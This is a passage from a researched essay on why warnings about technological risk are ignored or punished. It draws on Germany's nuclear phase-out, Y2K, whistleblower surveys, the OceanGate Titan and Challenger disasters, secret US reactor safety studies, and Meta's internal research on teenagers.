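Germany's retreat from nuclear power was probably a much more expensive case. After Fukushima, the government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity within a few years. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they put the annual cost at about $12 billion, mostly from some 1,100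 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Suppose the ten reactors closed by the end of 2017 would each have melted down once in 4,000 years on average, the historical rate worldwide. Together they would have had one meltdown every 400 years. At a cost of €5 billion a year, closing them is justified under the C/L rule only if a meltdown would cost more than €2,000 billion. That is roughly ten times the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the cost of Fukushima, where three cores melted.

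This calculation leaves out nuclear waste, and the estimate of deaths depends on models of how pollution affects health. The danger of nuclear power was also real, since reactors do melt down. The mistake, if there was one, was to compare nuclear power with perfect safety when the actual alternative was coal. Far fewer people would have died if Germany had closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones. Hansen and Tickner make a similar omission in discussing the halt in American reactor orders. They count accidents, waste and cost against nuclear power, and they quote a critic who says the halt increased dependence on fossil fuels, but they don't estimate how many people those fuels killed.

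Warnings about media and children have a particularly poor record. In 1941 an American paediatrician judged more than half of the children she studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, according to a 2020 article by the psychologist Amy Orben. Similar fears followed about television, video games and then social media. Orben describes a cycle in which a new medium becomes popular with young people, adults grow alarmed, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because research on the previous medium doesn't carry over, and another medium arrives before they reach firm conclusions.

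This history is a good reason to start by assigning the next such warning a low probability, but it can't show that the warning is false. A later medium could harm children even if radio didn't. Orben's own complaint is largely that research moves too slowly for policymakers to learn which fears are justified while they can still act. Repeated false alarms may also do harm that C usually leaves out, because parents who have heard the same warning about four different machines may ignore it when it is true.

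### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

Many early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1975 became 75. By the 1990s engineers were warning that on 1 January 2000 computers might read 00 as 1900 and fail, or miscalculate anything that depended on a date. By common estimates, companies and governments spent $300 billion or more on repairs. The day passed with few serious problems, and many people decided that the warnings had been a fraud or a panic.

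People couldn't tell from the quiet day whether the repairs had worked or had never been necessary, but they could see the money that had been spent. The European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons* volume describes this as a general pattern: the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and come later. A manager who prevents a disaster may therefore look worse than one who never faced the risk.

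One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare countries. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared later or spent much less than the United States and Britain, but also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the money was wasted. The comparison is imperfect, though, because countries that started late could use software that American suppliers had already repaired, and some of them relied less on computers.

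Tests on the machines give more direct evidence. Engineers who set clocks forward before the deadline found that some systems failed, and they missed a few faults. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The danger was real, though nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary. To work out which faults would have stopped payments, a bank would need a list of the faults its testers found, not just the invoices.

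## What happens to people who raise downsides, and why?

A warning can't help if the only person who could give it keeps quiet. Researchers have mostly studied this problem through whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing such as fraud or broken safety rules, usually at their own workplace. Many whistleblowers suffer for doing so, but estimates of how many depend on whom the researchers ask.

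### How often are people penalised?

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57% to 67% of the cases, a range that reflects inconclusive sources for some of them. At least 27% of the whistleblowers were harassed, at least 20% lost their jobs unfairly, and four of the 30 received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half of them, though it helped the careers of at least 17%.

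Lists of notable whistleblowers probably overstate how often whistleblowers face retaliation, because a dramatic firing helps make a case famous. But the lists also leave out people whose reports achieved nothing, some of whom may have suffered just as much. At least 43% of the 30 whistleblowers worried about retaliation. Since all of them spoke up anyway, we can't tell from that figure how many other people stayed silent because of the same fear.

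Large surveys avoid the bias towards famous cases. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. Typically, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year, and 72% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 46% said they had faced retaliation. The same organization's *U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives a figure of 49% for the United States.

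These figures are based on employees' perceptions, and someone who gets a poor appraisal after making a complaint may mistake it for revenge. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes an Australian and New Zealand survey that partly deals with this problem by also asking managers and compliance staff about cases they had handled or knew of. The survey covered 17,778 people in 46 organisations.

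| Source | Who described the treatment | Retaliation or bad treatment | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | Press and academic reports on 30 whistleblowers | 57–67% | Famous cases |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 42 countries | Employees who had reported misconduct | 46% | Employees may mistake other setbacks for retaliation |
| Brown | Employees who had reported misconduct | 42% | The organisations took an unusual interest in whistleblowing |
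| Brown | Managers and compliance staff | 34% | They may excuse their own organisation |

Even the people with the most reason to defend their employers thought that a third of the people who reported problems had fared badly. Most of the harm was informal. About four in five of those who reported problems described effects such as stress or isolation, and about half described at least one formal penalty, such as a demotion. Some of the stress comes from the investigation itself rather than from retaliation, but colleagues who see it may still decide not to get involved.

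Treatment also depended on whom the reporter accused. On a scale from 1 ("very badly") to 5 ("very well"), managers' treatment of reporters averaged about 3.3 when the wrongdoer was an ordinary employee and about 2.3 when the wrongdoer was a senior manager.

Surveys disagree much more about how many people speak up. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, by Wetherell and Pendell, puts the share at 40%, while the Ethics & Compliance Initiative puts it at 72%. Reporting also doesn't always rise when retaliation falls. In the United States, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found less perceived retaliation in 2023 than in 2020, yet the share of witnesses who reported misconduct fell from 71% to 64%.

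None of these surveys measured what happens to an engineer who says that a legal product is dangerous. She may fare better than a whistleblower because she isn't accusing anyone of a crime, or worse because whistleblower laws often don't cover her.

### What employees keep to themselves

Interviews uncover these ordinary worries better than surveys do. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying management part-time. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about something they considered important. The most common subject was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, which 37.5% mentioned, while 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked and 20% about ethics or fairness. One man at a non-profit said staff generally didn't tell project directors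 about holes in the research.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of losing a job, a promotion or similar | 22.5% |
| Fear of upsetting or harming somebody else | 20% |

Retaliation in the legal sense ranked only fourth. Canadian public servants gave similar answers when asked why they had not acted on inappropriate behaviour at work. According to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence*, 54% thought a disclosure would make no difference, and 45% feared reprisal.

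Milliken and colleagues suggest why people are so afraid of being labeled troublemakers. Once coworkers see an employee that way, they hear his next question as an attempt to cause trouble. They stop telling him things and helping him, so his work gets worse, which seems to confirm that he was never much good. The researchers call this part of their account speculative, but several interviewees described something like it.

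Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also reluctant to raise it. Many employees can therefore know about a danger while the one manager who could remove it does not. The sample was small, came from a single university, and included many people from finance and consulting, so these proportions may not hold for engineers or scientists.

Even a small chance of punishment can keep someone quiet, because the speaker bears the risk while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose the engineer who found the jamming door lock thinks there is a 5% chance that she will lose her job for complaining, which would set her back $60,000. Her expected loss is $3,000. If she also thinks there is only a 10% chance that her manager will listen, speaking up makes sense only if a safe lock is worth more than $30,000 to her. It would be worth far more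 than that to the tenants, but she isn't one of them. If her manager were known to act on half of all complaints, the threshold would fall to $6,000, even though her job would be no safer.

### Blaming the messenger

Listeners can dislike a person who brings bad news even when that person did not cause it and has not accused anyone. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this.

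*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants could win an extra $2, depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a second, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the second assistant less likeable than winners did, although that assistant had no control over the number.

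In another experiment, people imagined a hospital visit where one nurse told them the result of a cancer test and a second was there to book their next appointment. Bad news made them like the first nurse less but didn't affect their opinion of the second. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected.

John and colleagues think that people are trying to make sense of chance, and that a hostile messenger is a convenient explanation. In one test, participants bet on whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost were more inclined to believe that the researcher who told them had wanted them to lose. People disliked the messenger less when the messenger's good motives were evident. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News* gives an example in which the assistant drawing the number would also earn money if the participant won. An apology or an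 expression of sympathy didn't reduce the dislike.

These experiments involved small stakes, strangers and imaginary scenarios, and nobody had the power to fire the messenger. They show how quickly the dislike arises, but not whether it lasts through years of working together. A safety engineer's motives are also harder to judge than a research assistant's. Her manager may suspect that she wants attention or is protecting herself in case something goes wrong.

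Brown's survey gives some indirect support. In the cases that managers and compliance staff described, the share of reporters who were treated badly rose to 54% when the report combined a public-interest concern with a personal grievance. A grievance gives listeners a reason to doubt the reporter's motives. But these mixed reports were also more likely to accuse a manager, and Brown attributes much of the difference to organisations handling them as mere personnel disputes. Suspicion about motives is sometimes correct, though a reporter with a grudge can still be right about the problem. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases and a moral motive in at least 87%, so many whistleblowers had both.

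### Too little time and too little power

A workplace can discourage people from looking for downsides even when no one there dislikes those who do. Of the 20 computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed, 18 had seen their own work produce unintended consequences, but none of them looked for such effects on their own initiative. They did so when a form required it or after something had gone wrong.

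Pressure to publish quickly was part of the reason. Someone who spends a month thinking about misuse publishes a month later than a rival who doesn't, and hiring committees count papers. One professor said that some AI researchers finish a paper three months after starting a project. Another said that junior academics were too busy to think about these issues, and didn't blame them.

Two researchers who discovered harmful effects only after publication wanted to add a warning to the paper, but found that they would have to retract it or add substantial new results. They also thought that reporting the problem could hurt their careers. University ethics boards protect people who take part in experiments, and the American rules that govern them forbid them to consider long-range effects on society. Several other researchers nevertheless assumed that their university's board would catch any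 danger to society.

Engineers may spot a problem and still be unable to act on it. For the 2023 paper *It's about power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked with software and interviewed 21, across five continents. Their ethical concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Software engineers are well paid and hard to replace compared with most workers, but many still lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Some couldn't risk their jobs, and others ran into their employers' commercial incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems isn't enough if they can't act on them. The respondents were people willing to discuss such concerns, so the study identifies obstacles but doesn't measure how common they are.

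Research on other occupations suggests that people keep quiet partly because they feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The experiment is important because surveys alone can't show whether feeling powerless leads to silence or results from it.

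### Optimism as a job requirement

The people who decide whether to build something are usually more hopeful about it than other well-informed people. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans who had recently become business owners. Many new businesses close within a few years, but 81% of these owners put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed.

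A team can become too optimistic without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 100 engineers consider an idea with a 20% chance of working. Their estimates vary, and only the five who put the chance above 50% leave their jobs to try it. All five founders are too optimistic, and the 95 engineers who could have warned them work elsewhere. The founders then hire people who share their enthusiasm.

Investors also select for optimism. A venture capital fund makes most of its profit from a few companies that grow enormously, so it looks for founders who expect their companies to do so. If a product injures strangers, the fund usually loses at most its investment. A founder who spends half of a meeting on possible harms gives the fund a reason to choose someone else.

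New research fields also depend on promises, since they need money and recruits before they have results. Sociologists who study technological expectations, such as Mads Borup and Harro van Lente, have described how a promise becomes an obligation once a funder has accepted it. Someone who then points out a serious downside threatens colleagues' salaries as well as their beliefs. One computer scientist interviewed by Do and colleagues said that researchers tend to present the effects of their work positively when they apply for grants.

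Optimism is useful because few people would attempt anything difficult if everyone waited for an accurate estimate of success, and some attempts that looked foolish have been very valuable. But optimists need someone else to look for the dangers, and they have little natural sympathy for the person who does.

### When a label replaces the argument

Calling someone a "Luddite" or a "doomer" (someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity) shifts the argument from the technology to the person. If an engineer says that a battery overheats at 60 degrees, a colleague can check the claim with a thermometer. If the colleague calls her a Luddite instead, they end up discussing whether she is on the right side, which no measurement can settle, and the easiest way for her to prove her loyalty is to stop raising the problem.

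The best-known recent case against technology's critics is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He argues that economies can grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can keep them growing forever. In his view, growth pays for nearly everything else that people value, including help for the poor, so delaying technology harms people, even if nobody can identify them. By this reasoning, caution is to blame when a patient dies in 2030 of a disease that a faster-moving industry would have cured in 2029. Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power, which he thinks precaution held back, causing enormous harm.

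Much of this is reasonable. Germany, for instance, probably caused many deaths from coal smoke by closing its reactors. Andreessen also writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, and he praises free discussion and challenges to expert authority.

Andreessen lists "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. Some of these are also the names of departments in technology companies. An employee who works in risk management may find it hard to believe that her investor is hostile only to the idea and not to the people who work on it. Andreessen also calls preventable deaths that result from holding back AI "a form of murder". His argument that delay does harm would support comparing that harm with the harm a delay might prevent, but calling the deaths from delay murder makes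 the comparison sound indecent.

Critics of technology do the same thing when they dismiss an engineer's evidence because the engineer owns shares in the company. The shares are a reason to check the evidence, but they don't show that it is false.

### OceanGate and the Titan

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, charged passengers $250,000 each to visit the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan (Bahgat, 2025, *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*). Titan had a carbon-fibre hull, although most builders of deep-diving craft use metal.

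In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan, then called Cyclops 2. In his quality report (2018), he recorded that the engineering director had refused to give him the window's pressure test results. WMEX quotes him as writing that the company had dismissed his earlier concerns "on several occasions" and that Titan "should not be manned during any of the upcoming trials".

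The BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* describes the meeting that followed. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, said he understood the risk and that diving in Titan would be "one of the safest things I will ever do". OceanGate fired Lochridge immediately afterwards.

Lochridge then went to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects whistleblowers on workplace safety. An official there called it a "fairly complex case" in an email with the subject line *OceanGate manned submersible Cyclops 2* (2018). OSHA passed his concerns to the Coast Guard that February. In March, according to the BBC, OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 toward its legal costs.

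OceanGate also sued Lochridge for breach of contract, fraud and misuse of trade secrets. Good Morning America reports that the company accused him of giving confidential information to OSHA and of falsely claiming that it had fired him for whistleblowing. Lochridge countersued. They settled in November 2018, and GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing* reports that the terms required him to withdraw his whistleblower claim. He is one of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's study.

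Outsiders had no more success. In March 2018 more than three dozen people from the submersible industry and related fields signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Rob McCallum, an expedition leader, had urged Rush to have Titan independently certified. In emails to McCallum that year, Rush called such warnings "a serious personal insult". The engineering director, Tony Nissen, later testified that OceanGate fired him too, in 2019, after he refused to let Titan dive to the Titanic.

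On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and the four people with him. A U.S. Coast Guard board of investigation reported in August 2025 that OceanGate had used firings and "the looming threat of being fired" to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns (CBS News). The investigators called the deaths preventable and named eight main causes, according to The Jerusalem Post. Titan had repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived, and that the company has wound down.

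Lochridge wrote his report five years before the disaster, so hindsight can't have shaped it. But he had inspected Titan's first hull, which OceanGate replaced after it cracked, and the second hull was the one that imploded. His objections to using carbon fibre without proper testing applied to both hulls, but he could not have found the damage that destroyed the second. If OceanGate had kept him, he would have been there in July 2022 when passengers heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced. OceanGate kept diving after the bang, which investigators later connected with damage to the hull.

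Punishment was only one cause of the Titan disaster. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that investigators also blamed the lack of American and international rules for such vessels. The Coast Guard itself had received Lochridge's concerns in 2018. Rush also seems to have believed what he told Lochridge, since he piloted the submersible himself.

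### Challenger and the gradual acceptance of risk

Engineers can also warn of a disaster, keep their jobs and still fail to prevent it. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

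After years of work on the records, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules. Many people had concluded that the managers knowingly broke those rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan began with a similar suspicion.

In Vaughan's account, the important changes happened earlier and in small steps. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring, which their design didn't allow for. They studied the damage, decided the joint still had a large enough safety margin, and recommended that flights continue. More damage appeared on later flights, but each safe return made it look more like a normal feature of the boosters. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Some of the engineers who opposed the last launch had helped write the earlier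 assessments that accepted the risk.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers were able to argue their case against it by telephone for hours, but their evidence was poor. They pointed out that the worst leak of hot gas had occurred during the coldest launch, at 53°F (12°C). The managers replied that gas had also leaked during a launch at 75°F. The engineers had largely left out the flights without damage. When a presidential commission later included every flight, it found damage after all four launches below 65°F, but after only three of the 20 warmer ones.

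The managers did apply pressure. A senior Thiokol executive told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol also reduced the responsibilities of two employees, Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, after they testified about the decision. But this happened after the accident, so it can't explain the Challenger launch. A law against retaliation would have helped Boisjoly and McDonald, but the damaged seals would still have looked normal in 1985.

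Vaughan's explanation may also fit part of the OceanGate case. Titan had reached the Titanic several times before it imploded, and each safe return made the critics seem more mistaken. Unlike NASA and Thiokol, OceanGate had got rid of people who might have questioned that impression.

### Does resistance filter out weak warnings?

Managers who resist critics have a serious defence. Most organisations hear far more worries than they can act on, and a company that stopped work for every objection would never finish anything. In the 2024 financial year the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips, according to Beri and Baker, and gave awards to only 47 people. The other tips weren't necessarily false, because the commission pays only for information that leads to large penalties, and cases take years. But many were of no use to it, and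 staff still had to read them.

Resistance might also improve the warnings. A critic who expects hard questions will collect evidence first. And if speaking up could hurt them, people with vague worries may stay silent, so managers hear mainly from those who are sure.

Whether this works depends on what the filter responds to. Suppose staff have 100 concerns about a product, ten of which are about real dangers.

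| Filter | Real dangers that get through | Unfounded worries that get through | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| An engineer spends an hour checking each concern | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| A penalty that silences half the staff at random | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| A penalty that mostly silences the unsure | 7 | 30 | 19% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a penalty improves the warnings only if people who are right are more willing to suffer it than people who are wrong. They may be somewhat more willing, since someone who has seen a bolt jam is surer than someone who has only wondered about it. But willingness also depends on savings, family, a visa and the chance of another job. A penalty may therefore silence a junior engineer with good evidence and a mortgage but not a confident crank with a private income. In this example, an hour of checking per warning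 works better than either penalty, though it takes 100 hours in total.

People can also demand too much evidence of a danger, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch. They were right that the engineers' charts were weak, but wrong to treat a weak case against launching as a reason to launch, when waiting for a warmer day would have done comparatively little harm. By the C/L rule, if a delay was a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, and would have prevented the failure, it was worth delaying at any risk above 0.1%. Nobody could have shown that the risk was that low, even though the engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail.

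## What followed when nuclear power and social media kept risk studies private?

Some organisations look for harms but keep the results private. The US Atomic Energy Commission did this in 1965 with a study of reactor accidents, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, later did the same with research on teenagers. Outsiders eventually obtained the findings in both cases. American utilities stopped ordering reactors within a few years, while Meta kept growing, so comparing the two helps test whether secrecy leads to backlash and whether backlash damages a technology.

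### The reactor study and its update

In the mid-1950s, companies that wanted to build reactors told Congress that they couldn't buy enough insurance. A congressional committee asked the Atomic Energy Commission how bad an accident could be, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out three cases. The worst would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). The scientists thought such an accident very unlikely, but their guesses of its yearly chance at each reactor ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Congress arranged $560 million of cover, 8% of the property damage in the worst case.

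This 1957 study, known as WASH-740, was public, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it. The secrecy began with the update, which Chet Holifield, a senior member of the committee, requested almost in passing in 1964 because he wanted new figures before Congress renewed the insurance law. Reactors had become several times larger, so each held more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team assumed that the core melted, the safety equipment failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. Its leader, Kenneth Downes, told officials that radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

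One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave deaths out of its report because the numbers were so uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction, so the famous figure comes from the team's working estimates. Its other estimates also changed. In December 1964 the scientists expected the worst case to be 40 to 100 times as bad as the 1957 estimate, but a few weeks later they put the damage at $17 billion, less than three times the 1957 figure.

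Officials hoped that a low probability would make these results less alarming, so they hired a contractor to estimate it. Using data from 1,500 reactor-years, the contractor was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 a year. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, as for failed attacks on a chatbot, would give about the same limit for 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The contractor thought the true chance was smaller but didn't have the data to show it.

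The commission needed a possible accident to look serious enough to justify the insurance law but mild enough to keep the public's support. John Palfrey, one of the commissioners, warned his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish the study, but an industry committee saw the drafts in January 1965 and advised against it.

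The commission sided with the industry. In June its chairman conceded in a two-page letter to Congress that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but he gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the update. When the activist David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen didn't believe him, and that October he accused the commission in *The Nation* of suppressing the study.

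Walker thinks that scientists lost little, since the update mostly confirmed that a larger reactor could do more harm. He calls the decision understandable but "inept as well as ill-advised", because too many people knew about the work for it to stay secret. Walker was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the agency he was criticising. But he writes that the commission gave him full access to the records and left the conclusions to him.

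### How did the update come out?

All the accounts give 1973 as the year of release, but they differ on what prompted it. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) writes that the commission refused requests from activists and Senator Mike Gravel, then gave in when Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. WISE International, an antinuclear information service, credits a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the commission. Both accounts could be true, because a lawyer may threaten to sue over a request that an agency has refused.

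In the third account, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2017) says that somebody leaked the original 1957 study to the group in 1973. Lochbaum has probably confused the original with the update, because nuclear engineers were already complaining in February 1965 that people quoted the original out of context.

WASH-740, which was published, may have hurt the industry more than the update the commission hid. Time magazine judged that WASH-740's figures had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear plants than any critic's argument, and Wellock quotes a later chairman of the commission calling the study an "albatross around our necks". The commission's fear of a second such report was reasonable, but hiding the update let opponents accuse it of a cover-up as well as criticize the figures.

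### The emergency cooling hearings

A second secret concerned emergency cooling systems, which utilities were already installing. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency system is supposed to flood the core before it melts. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) describes tests that researchers in Idaho ran in late 1970 and early 1971 on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core.

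The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting an accident were unreliable, but not that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Unlike the Brookhaven update, the results were new information about a particular safety system. The commission tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work, partly because it was seeking money for a new type of reactor.

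News of the tests got out anyway, and the commission held public hearings on its cooling rules from January 1972 to July 1973. A coalition of 60 citizen groups took part, according to Time. The hearings took up 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages, and revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted the rules. Opponents accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. The final rule made small but important changes, so the critics had found something worth fixing.

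Some of the dissenters paid for speaking, while others decided that they had to leave first:

- Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled in his memoir that Holifield told him to consider leaving nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg lost his post in 1973, though he had also disagreed with officials about which reactors to develop.
- Carl Hocevar, who had worked at the Idaho laboratory for seven years, resigned in 1974 to join the Union of Concerned Scientists. In *AEC Letter*, addressed to the commission's chairman, he wrote that he wanted to be "free to tell the American people the truth".
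- Three General Electric engineers quit in 1976 to campaign for limits on new reactors in California. Time's *The San Jose Three* reports that nobody doubted their sincerity, but that their timing raised questions.
- Robert Pollard, a government safety engineer, resigned the same year and called the Indian Point plant near New York "an accident waiting to happen", as Time's *Weighing the Evidence* recounts.

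The plant's owner replied to Pollard that the plant had run for 12 years without harming the public. This is weak evidence of safety, because a reactor whose core melted once in 4,000 years on average, the historical rate, would still have a 99.7% chance of running for 12 years without a meltdown.

Insiders could also exaggerate. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the commission, estimated that permitted radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, and later raised this to 32,000. They assumed that everyone in the country received the maximum dose allowed for the public. Most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1% of that permitted in gases. Most radiation experts rejected the estimate, but the commission proposed reducing permitted releases about a hundredfold.

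In 1974 Congress divided the commission into a research agency and a safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. The split was partly a rebuke to the old commission and partly an attempt to help the industry. Perkins, writing for WISE International, says that controversy over safety forced the change, and critics had complained for years that one agency was both promoting and policing reactors. Walker points out that the proposal became urgent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when President Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster.

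### Why did utilities stop ordering reactors?

Reactor orders rose sharply in the mid-1960s. By Walker's count, manufacturers sold four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The table gives figures for later years from the US Energy Information Administration.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | News of the cooling tests gets out |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | Cooling hearings begin |
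| 1973 | 42 | 0 | Update released, hearings end, oil embargo begins |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | Congress splits the commission |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | Seven states vote on limiting nuclear power |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Three Mile Island accident |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | |

Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they ordered after 1973. The collapse came soon after the update's release. If the disclosures put utilities off, they must have done so indirectly, by turning voters, judges or regulators against reactors. The industry had known since 1965 how bad the update's results were, and it still went on to have its biggest boom. Orders also rose throughout the cooling hearings.

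Weaker demand for electricity is a better explanation. Demand had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities ordered plants expecting that to continue. From 1973 to 1983 it rose by only about a quarter, so utilities needed roughly a quarter of the extra electricity they had planned for. They also cancelled or postponed many coal plants, which hidden accident studies cannot explain.

Reactors also cost far more than their builders had promised. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 reactors begun from 1966 to 1977 had cost on average about three times the original estimates, excluding interest. Even those begun in 1966 and 1967, before the dispute over emergency cooling, had cost about twice as much as planned. Tougher safety rules caused some of the later increases, and public distrust may have encouraged those rules. But the builders had also moved to much larger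 designs before they had experience running them.

Nuclear power's collapse began five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started it. Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, and they cancelled 48 more in the next four years. The accident probably contributed to the later cancellations, because regulators responded with new requirements that made unfinished plants more expensive.

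Public opinion also changed later than orders did, and most Americans still supported nuclear power in the years when orders collapsed. A 1975 Harris poll found that 63% favoured building more nuclear plants and 19% opposed it. In 1976 voters in seven states, including California, rejected measures that would have restricted nuclear power. Walker reports that no survey found more opponents than supporters of new plants until after Three Mile Island, and that even then the public didn't want to close existing ones.

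Distrust of the commission had other sources, including warm water discharged into rivers, a failed plan to bury waste in Kansas, and the Vietnam War. Walker quotes a student who thought a government scientist had argued well but couldn't be believed because "He works for the government."

Daniel Ford, who worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, is one of the strongest advocates of the view that officials covered up the dangers of nuclear power. Yet the abstract of his *The cult of the atom* attributes the industry's collapse to breakdowns, cost overruns, cancellations and public scepticism after Three Mile Island. The cover-up probably made that scepticism worse, but it looks like a minor cause of the collapse. Making decisions in private did not by itself prevent nuclear power from succeeding. France's government adopted a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a parliamentary vote,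 and by the late 1980s reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

### What Meta's researchers found about teenagers

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents from Facebook, now Meta. The source was Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied thousands of pages before leaving. She also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in October she told a Senate committee that the company put profit before safety.

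According to the best-known slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Another slide showed that the figure, 32%, applied to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that the survey had asked about 12 problems, and that on all of them except body image, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The company added that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers.

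Other findings emerged later, and some were stronger.

| Finding | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made them feel worse | Survey | Girls had to judge the cause of their own feelings |
| 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week | Survey, 2021 | No comparison with school or other apps |
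| People who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely | Experiment, 2020 | Participants knew they had stopped and may have expected to feel better |

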